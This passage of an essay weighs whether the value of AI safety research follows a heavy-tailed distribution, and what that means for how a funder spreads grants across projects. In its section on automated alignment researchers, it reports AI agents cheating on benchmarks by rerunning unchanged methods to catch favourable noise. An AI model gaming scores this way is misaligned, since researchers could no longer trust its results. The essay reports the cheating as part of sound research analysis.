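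Taleb and Cirillo distinguish three ways of imposing the limit. An analyst can discard payoffs above H, count them all as H, or compress the tail smoothly so that payoffs approach H without reaching it. In the example with H = 1,000, the mean is 16, 21 or 24, depending on the method. The table uses the second method, which fits a project powerful enough to remove all the risk. Smooth compression fits better if the last part of the risk is the hardest to remove. The choice of method matters less than the size of H.

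### Asking people what grants were worth

None of the direct evidence on safety research gives a tail exponent. Sempere's experiment comes closest to measuring value because he asked about the payoff itself, though the answers were opinions rather than observed payoffs.

He chose nine grants that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, made in 2018 to reduce risks from AI. Six researchers whose judgment he trusted estimated how valuable each grant had turned out to be, compared with the other grants and with what would have happened without it. They judged the grants rather than the projects because some projects could have found money elsewhere.

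Participants first estimated the grants' value in two ways. They compared pairs of grants, and an app turned the comparisons into a scale. They also compared each grant with a reference grant in its category, and the reference grants with a larger unit, a year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. One participant guessed that a year of his work reduces existential risk by 0.03 percent. After seeing both sets of results, participants gave a best guess, discussed the grants for an hour and then estimated again.

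Many participants assigned most of the value to one grant and rated several others as close to worthless. One gave 71 percent of the total to GovAI's grant, 3.3 times as much as to the next most valuable. Sempere compared the pattern to a power law or the 80/20 rule, "though a bit flatter". The participants disagreed about how much harm a grant could do.

A lead of that size is weak evidence about the exponent. In a Pareto sample of any size, the largest payoff is more than 3.3 times the second largest with probability 3.3^(−α), which is 43 percent for α = 0.7 and 21 percent for α = 1.3. Both exponents therefore fit this participant's ranking. Part of the spread also comes from differences in grant size, since one grant was for $100,000 and another for $1,145,000. Dividing each grant's value by its cost would give value per dollar, which is what a funder needs.

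The estimates were also unreliable. For each participant and grant, Sempere compared the 90 percent intervals from the two initial methods, and 19 of the 45 pairs did not overlap. After the discussion, the participants' intervals for GovAI's grant all overlapped, but this was easy because one ran from 0.1 to 1,000. Another ran from 48 to 90. Sempere suspected that most intervals were too narrow, perhaps because some participants were estimating expected values rather than the range of possible values. He also noted that group pressure could have produced some of the agreement.

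Random error in the judgments widens the spread, as it does in surveys of patent owners. Asking for expected values narrows it, because averaging over a project's possible effects leaves out its best and worst outcomes. Nine grants are too few to correct for either effect.

### How concentrated algorithmic progress has been

Researchers can measure progress in AI capabilities more easily than progress in safety. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much individual innovations reduced the computing power needed to train language models. It expresses each reduction as a compute-equivalent gain, so a method that reaches the same performance with a hundredth of the computing power has a gain of 100.

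They trained small models with one component removed or replaced, then compared how different designs improved with scale. Most single changes gave gains below 1.5, and a handful approached or exceeded 2. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave a much larger gain over the older design it replaced, the LSTM.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold over an LSTM at 2023 computing budgets. Switching to the Transformer contributed a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing a budget between model size and training data, contributed 3.7, and the remaining changes together contributed 2.6. Because these factors multiply, the researchers divide up the logarithm of the total, with the Transformer accounting for 72 percent and Chinchilla scaling for 16 percent.

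The study provides strong evidence that a few innovations produced most of the measured progress, but it doesn't provide a tail exponent. It covers a short list of innovations that researchers already considered important, and leaves out the ideas that failed. It also measures efficiency, not value, and a change that makes training more efficient may increase risk, reduce it or leave it unchanged.

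Individual contributions are hard to separate. When Gundlach and colleagues tested innovations together, the combined gain was 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains. Some of the innovations evidently overlapped in their effects, so the value of each depends on which others are already in use.

The size of a gain also depends on the performance threshold and compute budget at which researchers measure it. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at an easy threshold and 29-fold at a harder one. Its estimated advantage is about 77-fold at the compute budget of 2017 and 352-fold at that of 2023. The 2023 figure is an extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters. However, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling still accounted for most of the gain on a logarithmic scale when the assumed difference in scaling was up to 25 percent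 larger or smaller. If safety methods behave similarly, a test on small models could miss the most valuable one.

### Scoring many alignment methods

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, scored a much larger number of safety ideas on a common scale. They used AI agents based on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to invent methods of training a specific fault out of a smaller model. The ten faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

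For each fault, Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks. The score on a benchmark is the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

The overall score is the geometric mean across the benchmarks, and it is zero if the model fails to improve on even one of them. The rules disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities. The agents produced 1,601 methods. For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

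Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the faults. On three of these faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging general abilities. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, although the humans could not revise their ideas after a test.

The scores run from zero to one, so they cannot have a power-law tail. They also measure performance on tests, which can be distributed very differently from value. Suppose an untrained model fails in 10 percent of important decisions, it will make 1,000 independent decisions, and a single failure causes a catastrophe.

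| Possible improvement achieved | Remaining failure rate | Chance of no failure in 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 1 percent | 0.004 percent |
| 99 percent | 0.1 percent | 37 percent |
| 99.99 percent | 0.001 percent | 99 percent |

Raising the score from 0.90 to 0.99 makes a safe outcome more than 8,000 times as likely. If harm were instead proportional to the number of failures, the same improvement would increase the benefit by only a tenth. The benchmarks cannot show which assumption is closer to the truth, so value could vary widely even if scores vary little.

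The 1,601 methods are not independent draws either. The agents read one another's results and built on them, and 98 percent of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach. The top score in each ranking also tends to be an overestimate, because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy measurements. Chen and colleagues confirmed 39 cases of cheating, 26 of which involved agents trying to exploit this noise by rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also had agents compete with human researchers, this time at training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. Success on that problem is again a proxy for reducing risk.

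In a further test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best resulting model scored 65 percent on a simulated audit of all ten faults. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. The new data looks valuable compared with the early version. But if Anthropic would have done its usual training anyway, using the new data instead would have lowered the score, and the main benefit would be needing only about 2,400 training examples.

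## Whether any of the measured regimes carries over to AI safety research

Nobody has estimated a tail exponent for AI safety research, so anyone who wants to use one has to borrow it from a field with recorded payoffs. The argument for borrowing has four premises:

1. Payoffs to innovation have tail exponents near or below one.
2. Safety research produces its payoffs by a similar process.
3. The value of safety research has a scale comparable to that of the measured payoffs.
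4. The upper limit on that value is too far away to matter for the number of projects a funder supports.

If all four hold, a few projects will provide most of the value, and a funder who cannot identify them in advance should spread money widely.

### Who has borrowed an exponent, and from what

*Economic returns of research* (Sornette and Zajdenweber, 1998) applied a Pareto law to research in general. Sornette and Zajdenweber had no data on research returns, so they used box-office takings, reasoning that films and research both depend on talent, hard work, investment and luck. For the 100 highest-grossing films of 1993, from *Jurassic Park* at $868 million down to about $23 million, the exponent was 1.3. The biggest successes of each year from 1977 to 1994 gave exponents of around 1.5.

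Sornette and Zajdenweber then built a model of a national economy. Each year the country spends a fixed share of its income on research and gets back c·v for every dollar, where c is the productivity of research and v is a Pareto draw with a minimum of 1. The average of v is 4.3 when α = 1.3, so research pays for itself on average if c is above about a quarter. It may still lose money in most years. If c is one third, research returns 1.4 times its cost on average, but v reaches the break-even level of 3 in only 24 percent of years. They conclude that even decades of results can be too few to show whether research pays.

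They add that they cannot rule out an exponent below one. At α = 2/3, they put the largest discovery's typical share of all the wealth created at about a fifth. That looks too low, because the total is then on average three times the value of the largest discovery, which makes the average share at least a third. Box-office figures are weak evidence about research, and the exponent of 1.3 is best read as an illustration.

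In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) used data on actual innovations and found that the top tenth in their samples held 48 to 93 percent of the returns. They advised governments to judge a technology programme by its few big successes rather than condemn it for having many failures. A programme often needs a sizeable number of projects to be fairly sure of one notable success, and even with a large number its total return is unpredictable. A wide lognormal would support this advice as well as a distribution with an infinite mean. But the advice does assume that a few projects dominate the returns, which the data show for commercial innovation but not for safety research.

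Philanthropic funders have relied on case histories. In 2016 Open Philanthropy suggested that high-risk philanthropy could be a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures, and said it was open to grants with a more than 90 percent chance of failure. It drew an analogy with venture capital and cited examples including the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the research behind the contraceptive pill. It did not fit a distribution, and it acknowledged that survivorship bias might affect its examples. A forum post, *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to count the successes and offered $1,500 to anyone who carried it out.

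The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, repeats the argument in *Hits-Based Giving* but warns that its models and intuitions are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, which can be a reason to prefer safer grants. The successes it lists from its own grants are in protein design, housing reform and farm animal welfare, with none in AI safety.

Similar claims appear in debates about careers and charities. *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work* describes the view that the impact of small groups has become much more heavy-tailed since the industrial revolution. *Cost-effectiveness distributions, power laws and scale invariance* claims that the cost-effectiveness of charitable programmes closely follows a power law, and cites, for example, a comparison of health programmes. However, safety researchers have no equivalent to health researchers' counts of the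 lives a programme saves.

### Exponents near or below one

The collected estimates for patents, licences and venture investments are mostly near or below one, and theorists of diversification have accepted them as reported. Ibragimov and Walden cite Scherer and colleagues and Silverberg and Verspagen for exponents "considerably less than one". But Scherer and colleagues also found exponents above one for drugs and only just below one for venture investments, and lognormal payoffs could also produce most of their figures.

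Someone defending the infinite-mean argument could instead claim only that a few projects produce most of the return. The data support this weaker claim for every commercial field in the report, and for a budget of 100 projects it often leads to the same decision as assuming an infinite mean. But it gives no reason to believe that the mean is infinite, so it cannot justify paying almost any price for one more project.

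### A similar process

Safety researchers, like inventors, try ideas that often fail, and researchers in general differ greatly in output. Sornette and Zajdenweber mention Lotka's finding that the number of papers per author follows a power law with an exponent of about one, and a 1957 study of 88 staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory that found a lognormal distribution. Paper counts don't measure value, but if a project's value is the product of the researcher's skill, the importance of the problem and the quality of the idea, it could vary even more than output does.

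However, much of the variation in commercial payoffs arises after the invention, as a company finds customers. A startup's sales can grow a thousandfold, but if ten companies develop the most advanced AI systems, adoption of a safety method that one of them uses can grow at most tenfold. Growth in the number of AI systems in use doesn't remove this difference, because it raises the value of every method by about the same factor, which leaves the exponent unchanged.

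A more promising reply is that problems may differ greatly in how much risk they carry. In the simulated innovation races, most of the tail came from differences in the size of the opportunities. If one way for AI systems to fail accounts for most of the danger, solving it would be worth far more than solving any other. Nobody has measured how much risk each problem carries, so it remains a guess that AI safety research resembles the simulated races in this respect.

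### A comparable scale

An exponent doesn't depend on units, so one for percentage points of risk can be compared with one for dollars. Worthless projects don't prevent the comparison either. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that research on future problems may produce safeguards that turn out to be infeasible, disproportionate or unnecessary. Like failed startups, such projects reduce the constant C but don't change α.

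Harmful projects are a more serious problem, because an investor can lose only what they put in, whereas a safety project could increase the risk from AI and do harm that far exceeds its cost. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) argues that realistic interventions can promote alignment in one sense and be counterproductive in another, because researchers have different threats in mind. For example, training a model to obey its user more reliably helps against the threat of a disobedient model but can worsen the threat of a malicious user.

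If harms have a tail as heavy as the benefits, spreading a budget across projects can make large harms more likely. Ibragimov's earlier theorem, which Ibragimov and Walden build on, covers payoffs that are symmetric around zero and have tail exponents below one. Under those conditions, a spread portfolio is more likely than a single project to exceed any given level of benefit and, by symmetry, any given level of harm.

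Funders can try to screen out the worst projects. Coefficient Giving considers how much damage a grant could do if it were badly misguided, and looks for grants whose worst case is acceptable. If this screening removes the extreme harms, the results for gains apply again. But a funder who has misunderstood the threat may screen out the wrong projects.

### A distant ceiling

If the earlier guesses are right, the total risk is at least a million times what the smallest worthwhile project removes, so 100 projects would have less than a 1 percent chance of including one that reaches the ceiling. To see how the ceiling limits the advantage of spreading a budget, suppose a funder divides it equally among n projects and no payoff can exceed H. A single payoff of n·z brings the average to at least z, so the ceiling doesn't affect the chance of exceeding an average of z as long as H is at least n·z.

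With 100 projects and H of one million, spreading is guaranteed to keep its full advantage for every average up to 10,000 times the minimum payoff. With H of 1,000, the guarantee extends only to averages up to 10 times the minimum. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) proves a result about capped losses similar to Ibragimov and Walden's.

All the projects reduce the same risk, but this reasoning treats each project's ceiling as separate. A commenter made a similar point about researchers in response to *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, which divided a 10 percent chance that the research community averts disaster by the number of researchers. The commenter objected that 500 people would have much more than half the chance that 1,000 people have, so each extra researcher adds less than the average.

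If a single funder's projects each remove only a small part of the risk, their contributions add up almost exactly. This assumption is reasonable for typical projects but fails for the rare project that removes a large part of the risk. Under a heavy tail, those rare projects provide most of the expected value. A distant ceiling can therefore be ignored when estimating a funder's likely results, but not when estimating the mean.

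### Four regimes for a budget of 100 projects

A funder could support 100 projects, or choose ten and give each ten times as much. The better choice depends on which distribution the payoffs follow.

| Regime | Process that would produce it | Closest measured field |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent below one | Growth that stops at random times, at a rate lower than the growth rate | University licences |
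| Exponent between one and two | Opportunities of very unequal size, with limits on the largest payoffs | New drugs |
| Lognormal | Many independent factors that multiply | German patents |
| Bounded with thresholds | A few steps, each of which succeeds or fails | Mansfield's industrial research projects |

#### An exponent below one

Many participants in Sempere's experiment assigned most of the value to a single grant, and the Transformer accounted for most of the measured progress in algorithms. Both findings are consistent with an exponent below one, but also with the other heavy-tailed regimes. The main evidence against an exponent below one is that no known process in safety research resembles a company's compounding growth.

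If the exponent is below one, the funder should spread the money over all 100 projects. Averaging pulls the return towards the mean, so when the mean is infinite, adding projects raises the typical return. *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* (2025) uses this idea to explain why spreading infinite-mean losses looks harmful. If α = 0.7 and payoffs are proportional to funding, the typical return per dollar is roughly three times as high with 100 projects as with ten. Funding only ten would be justified if their payoffs were about three times as large as average. The payoffs need not be exactly Pareto, since Chen and Wang describe similar results for some Burr and log-logistic distributions.

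Diversification keeps its advantage even if most projects fail and their failures are linked. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* proves this for projects that each return a Pareto-distributed amount if a triggering event happens and nothing otherwise. The events must be equally likely and the amounts independent, but the events can depend on one another in any way.

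Safety projects share a large unknown, which is how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) quotes Anthropic's view that the difficulty could lie anywhere "from very easy to impossible". Running 100 projects instead of ten is an advantage if the problem can be solved, but if it is impossible, all of them will achieve nothing.

Splitting money equally between projects is not always best when their exponents differ. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* gives a numerical example, with exponents of 0.15 and 0.75, in which moving money away from the heavier-tailed project does not seem to improve the return at every level.

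#### An exponent between one and two

The value of a safety method is limited in similar ways to the revenue of a best-selling drug, since there are few developers to adopt it and other methods may do the same job. But the exponents for drugs also reflect the very unequal sizes of drug markets, and safety problems may not differ as much in size.

If the mean is finite and payoffs are proportional to funding, spreading money over equally promising projects makes the return steadier but no higher on average. A funder who cares only about expected value should therefore ask how much good extra money would do in each project. For example, if payoffs grow as funding to the power 0.8, ten times the money produces only 6.3 times the payoff. Ten large projects then return 37 percent less than 100 small ones for the same total budget, so they need to be about 1.6 times as promising to be the better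 choice.

#### A lognormal

A safety method's value could be the product of how dangerous the problem is, how well the method works, how widely developers use it and how long they would otherwise have waited for something as good. If these four factors are independent and the logarithm of each has a standard deviation of 1, the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of 2, about the same as for European patents. These assumptions are not well supported, because some of the factors have upper limits and developers will probably use a method more widely if it works better.

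For 100 projects, this lognormal is almost indistinguishable from a Pareto with α = 1.3. The top 1 percent of projects hold 37 percent of the value under the lognormal and 35 percent under the Pareto. Under either distribution, the chance of having no project in the top 1 percent is 37 percent with 100 projects and 90 percent with ten. *How much does performance differ between people?* recommends making comparisons like these instead of asking whether a distribution is heavy-tailed.

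Forecasts could matter more than the number of projects. If a funder's forecasts explained a quarter of the variance in the logarithm of value, the tenth of candidates with the best forecasts would be worth about 3.9 times the average candidate. Forecasts that explained only 2 percent would be enough to find projects worth 1.6 times the average, the level that justified concentrating in the earlier example.

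Coefficient Giving reports that past performance predicts future results, but gives no figure for how well. Sempere's participants often disagreed even about grants made years earlier, which suggests that forecasts of safety research may be poor. A funder that trusts its own forecasts too much could lose the benefits of spreading its grants and gain little in return.

#### Bounded payoffs with thresholds

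In the simplest bounded case, a project either solves its problem or achieves nothing. What matters then is how the solutions combine. One solution may make the others redundant, or several partial results may all be necessary. If each project succeeds independently with probability 10 percent, n projects on one problem solve it with probability

1 − 0.9^n.

If five different problems all need solutions and the funder divides the projects equally among them, the probability of complete success is

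(1 − 0.9^(n/5))^5.

| Projects | One solution is enough | Five problems all need solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65 percent | 0.02 percent |
| 25 | 93 percent | 1.2 percent |
| 50 | 99.5 percent | 12 percent |
| 100 | 99.997 percent | 52 percent |
| 200 | almost 100 percent | 93 percent |

If one solution is enough, the first 25 projects provide nearly all the value, and the funder should spend the rest of the budget on something else. If five are necessary, 25 projects achieve almost nothing, and quadrupling the budget makes complete success about 45 times as likely, though neither case involves a heavy tail.

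Some safety strategies do combine methods in this way. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine defence in depth, which uses several protections so that safety holds even if some fail. They compare seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes, because redundant protections help only if they don't all fail under the same conditions.

The same concern affects how a funder should spread a budget. Suppose one solution is enough, but each approach has a 30 percent chance of failing in a way that makes every project using it useless. With 100 projects on one approach, the chance of success is 70 percent, and adding more projects would barely raise it. With 50 projects on each of two approaches that fail independently, the chance is 91 percent.

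The threshold model is too strict where partial progress has value. A method that halves harmful failures may help even if nobody prevents the rest. Payoffs can then vary continuously, with each further improvement adding less. In *Portfolio diversification under local and moderate deviations from power laws*, Ibragimov and Walden find that the usual case for diversification still holds when payoffs flatten out in this way and have finite means.

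### A method that every laboratory adopts

Suppose that ten laboratories each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the total risk is 65 percent. A new training method halves the risk at any laboratory that uses it. The total risk falls by 1.9 percentage points if one laboratory adopts the method and by 25 points if all ten do.

Bounded payoffs describe this case better than a power law does. Universal adoption makes the method only about 13 times as valuable as adoption by a single laboratory. Even a perfect method could remove no more than 65 points, and the payoff is already within a factor of three of that ceiling. Before anyone knows which methods laboratories will adopt, the field still looks heavy-tailed, because most candidate methods will achieve little and one may be worth many times the median.

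Once one safety method succeeds, less risk remains for other projects to remove, and a rival method that does the same job adds nothing. A funder should therefore back many candidate methods at the start, and move money to other problems once laboratories have settled on one.

Universal adoption also links the laboratories' failures. If a flaw in the method caused all the remaining risk, the laboratories would fail together or not at all, and the total risk would be 5 percent instead of 40. That is an improvement if a single failure is enough for a catastrophe. But if safe systems at other laboratories could contain one that failed, a shared flaw would remove that protection.

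### A result that is useful only with others

A researcher might find a reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving its developers, but this may reduce risk only if other researchers learn how to correct the model and developers are willing to delay a release to give them time. The patents on a drug depend on one another in a similar way.

In the example with five problems, the value of solving one depends on the chance that the other four are also solved. That chance is 2.8 percent if the programme has 25 projects and 60 percent if it has 100, so the same result is worth about 21 times as much in the larger programme.

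The funder should give most attention to the problems that are least likely to be solved. If it put 80 of its 100 projects into its favourite problem and five into each of the other four, the chance of solving all five would be 2.8 percent, compared with 52 percent for an equal split.

Adding up the payoffs would also mislead the funder. If all five results succeed, removing any one would lose the entire benefit, so each counts as having produced all of it, and the payoffs add up to five times the true total. The funder also could not use a distribution fitted to these payoffs to plan a larger programme, because each project's value would change with the programme's size.
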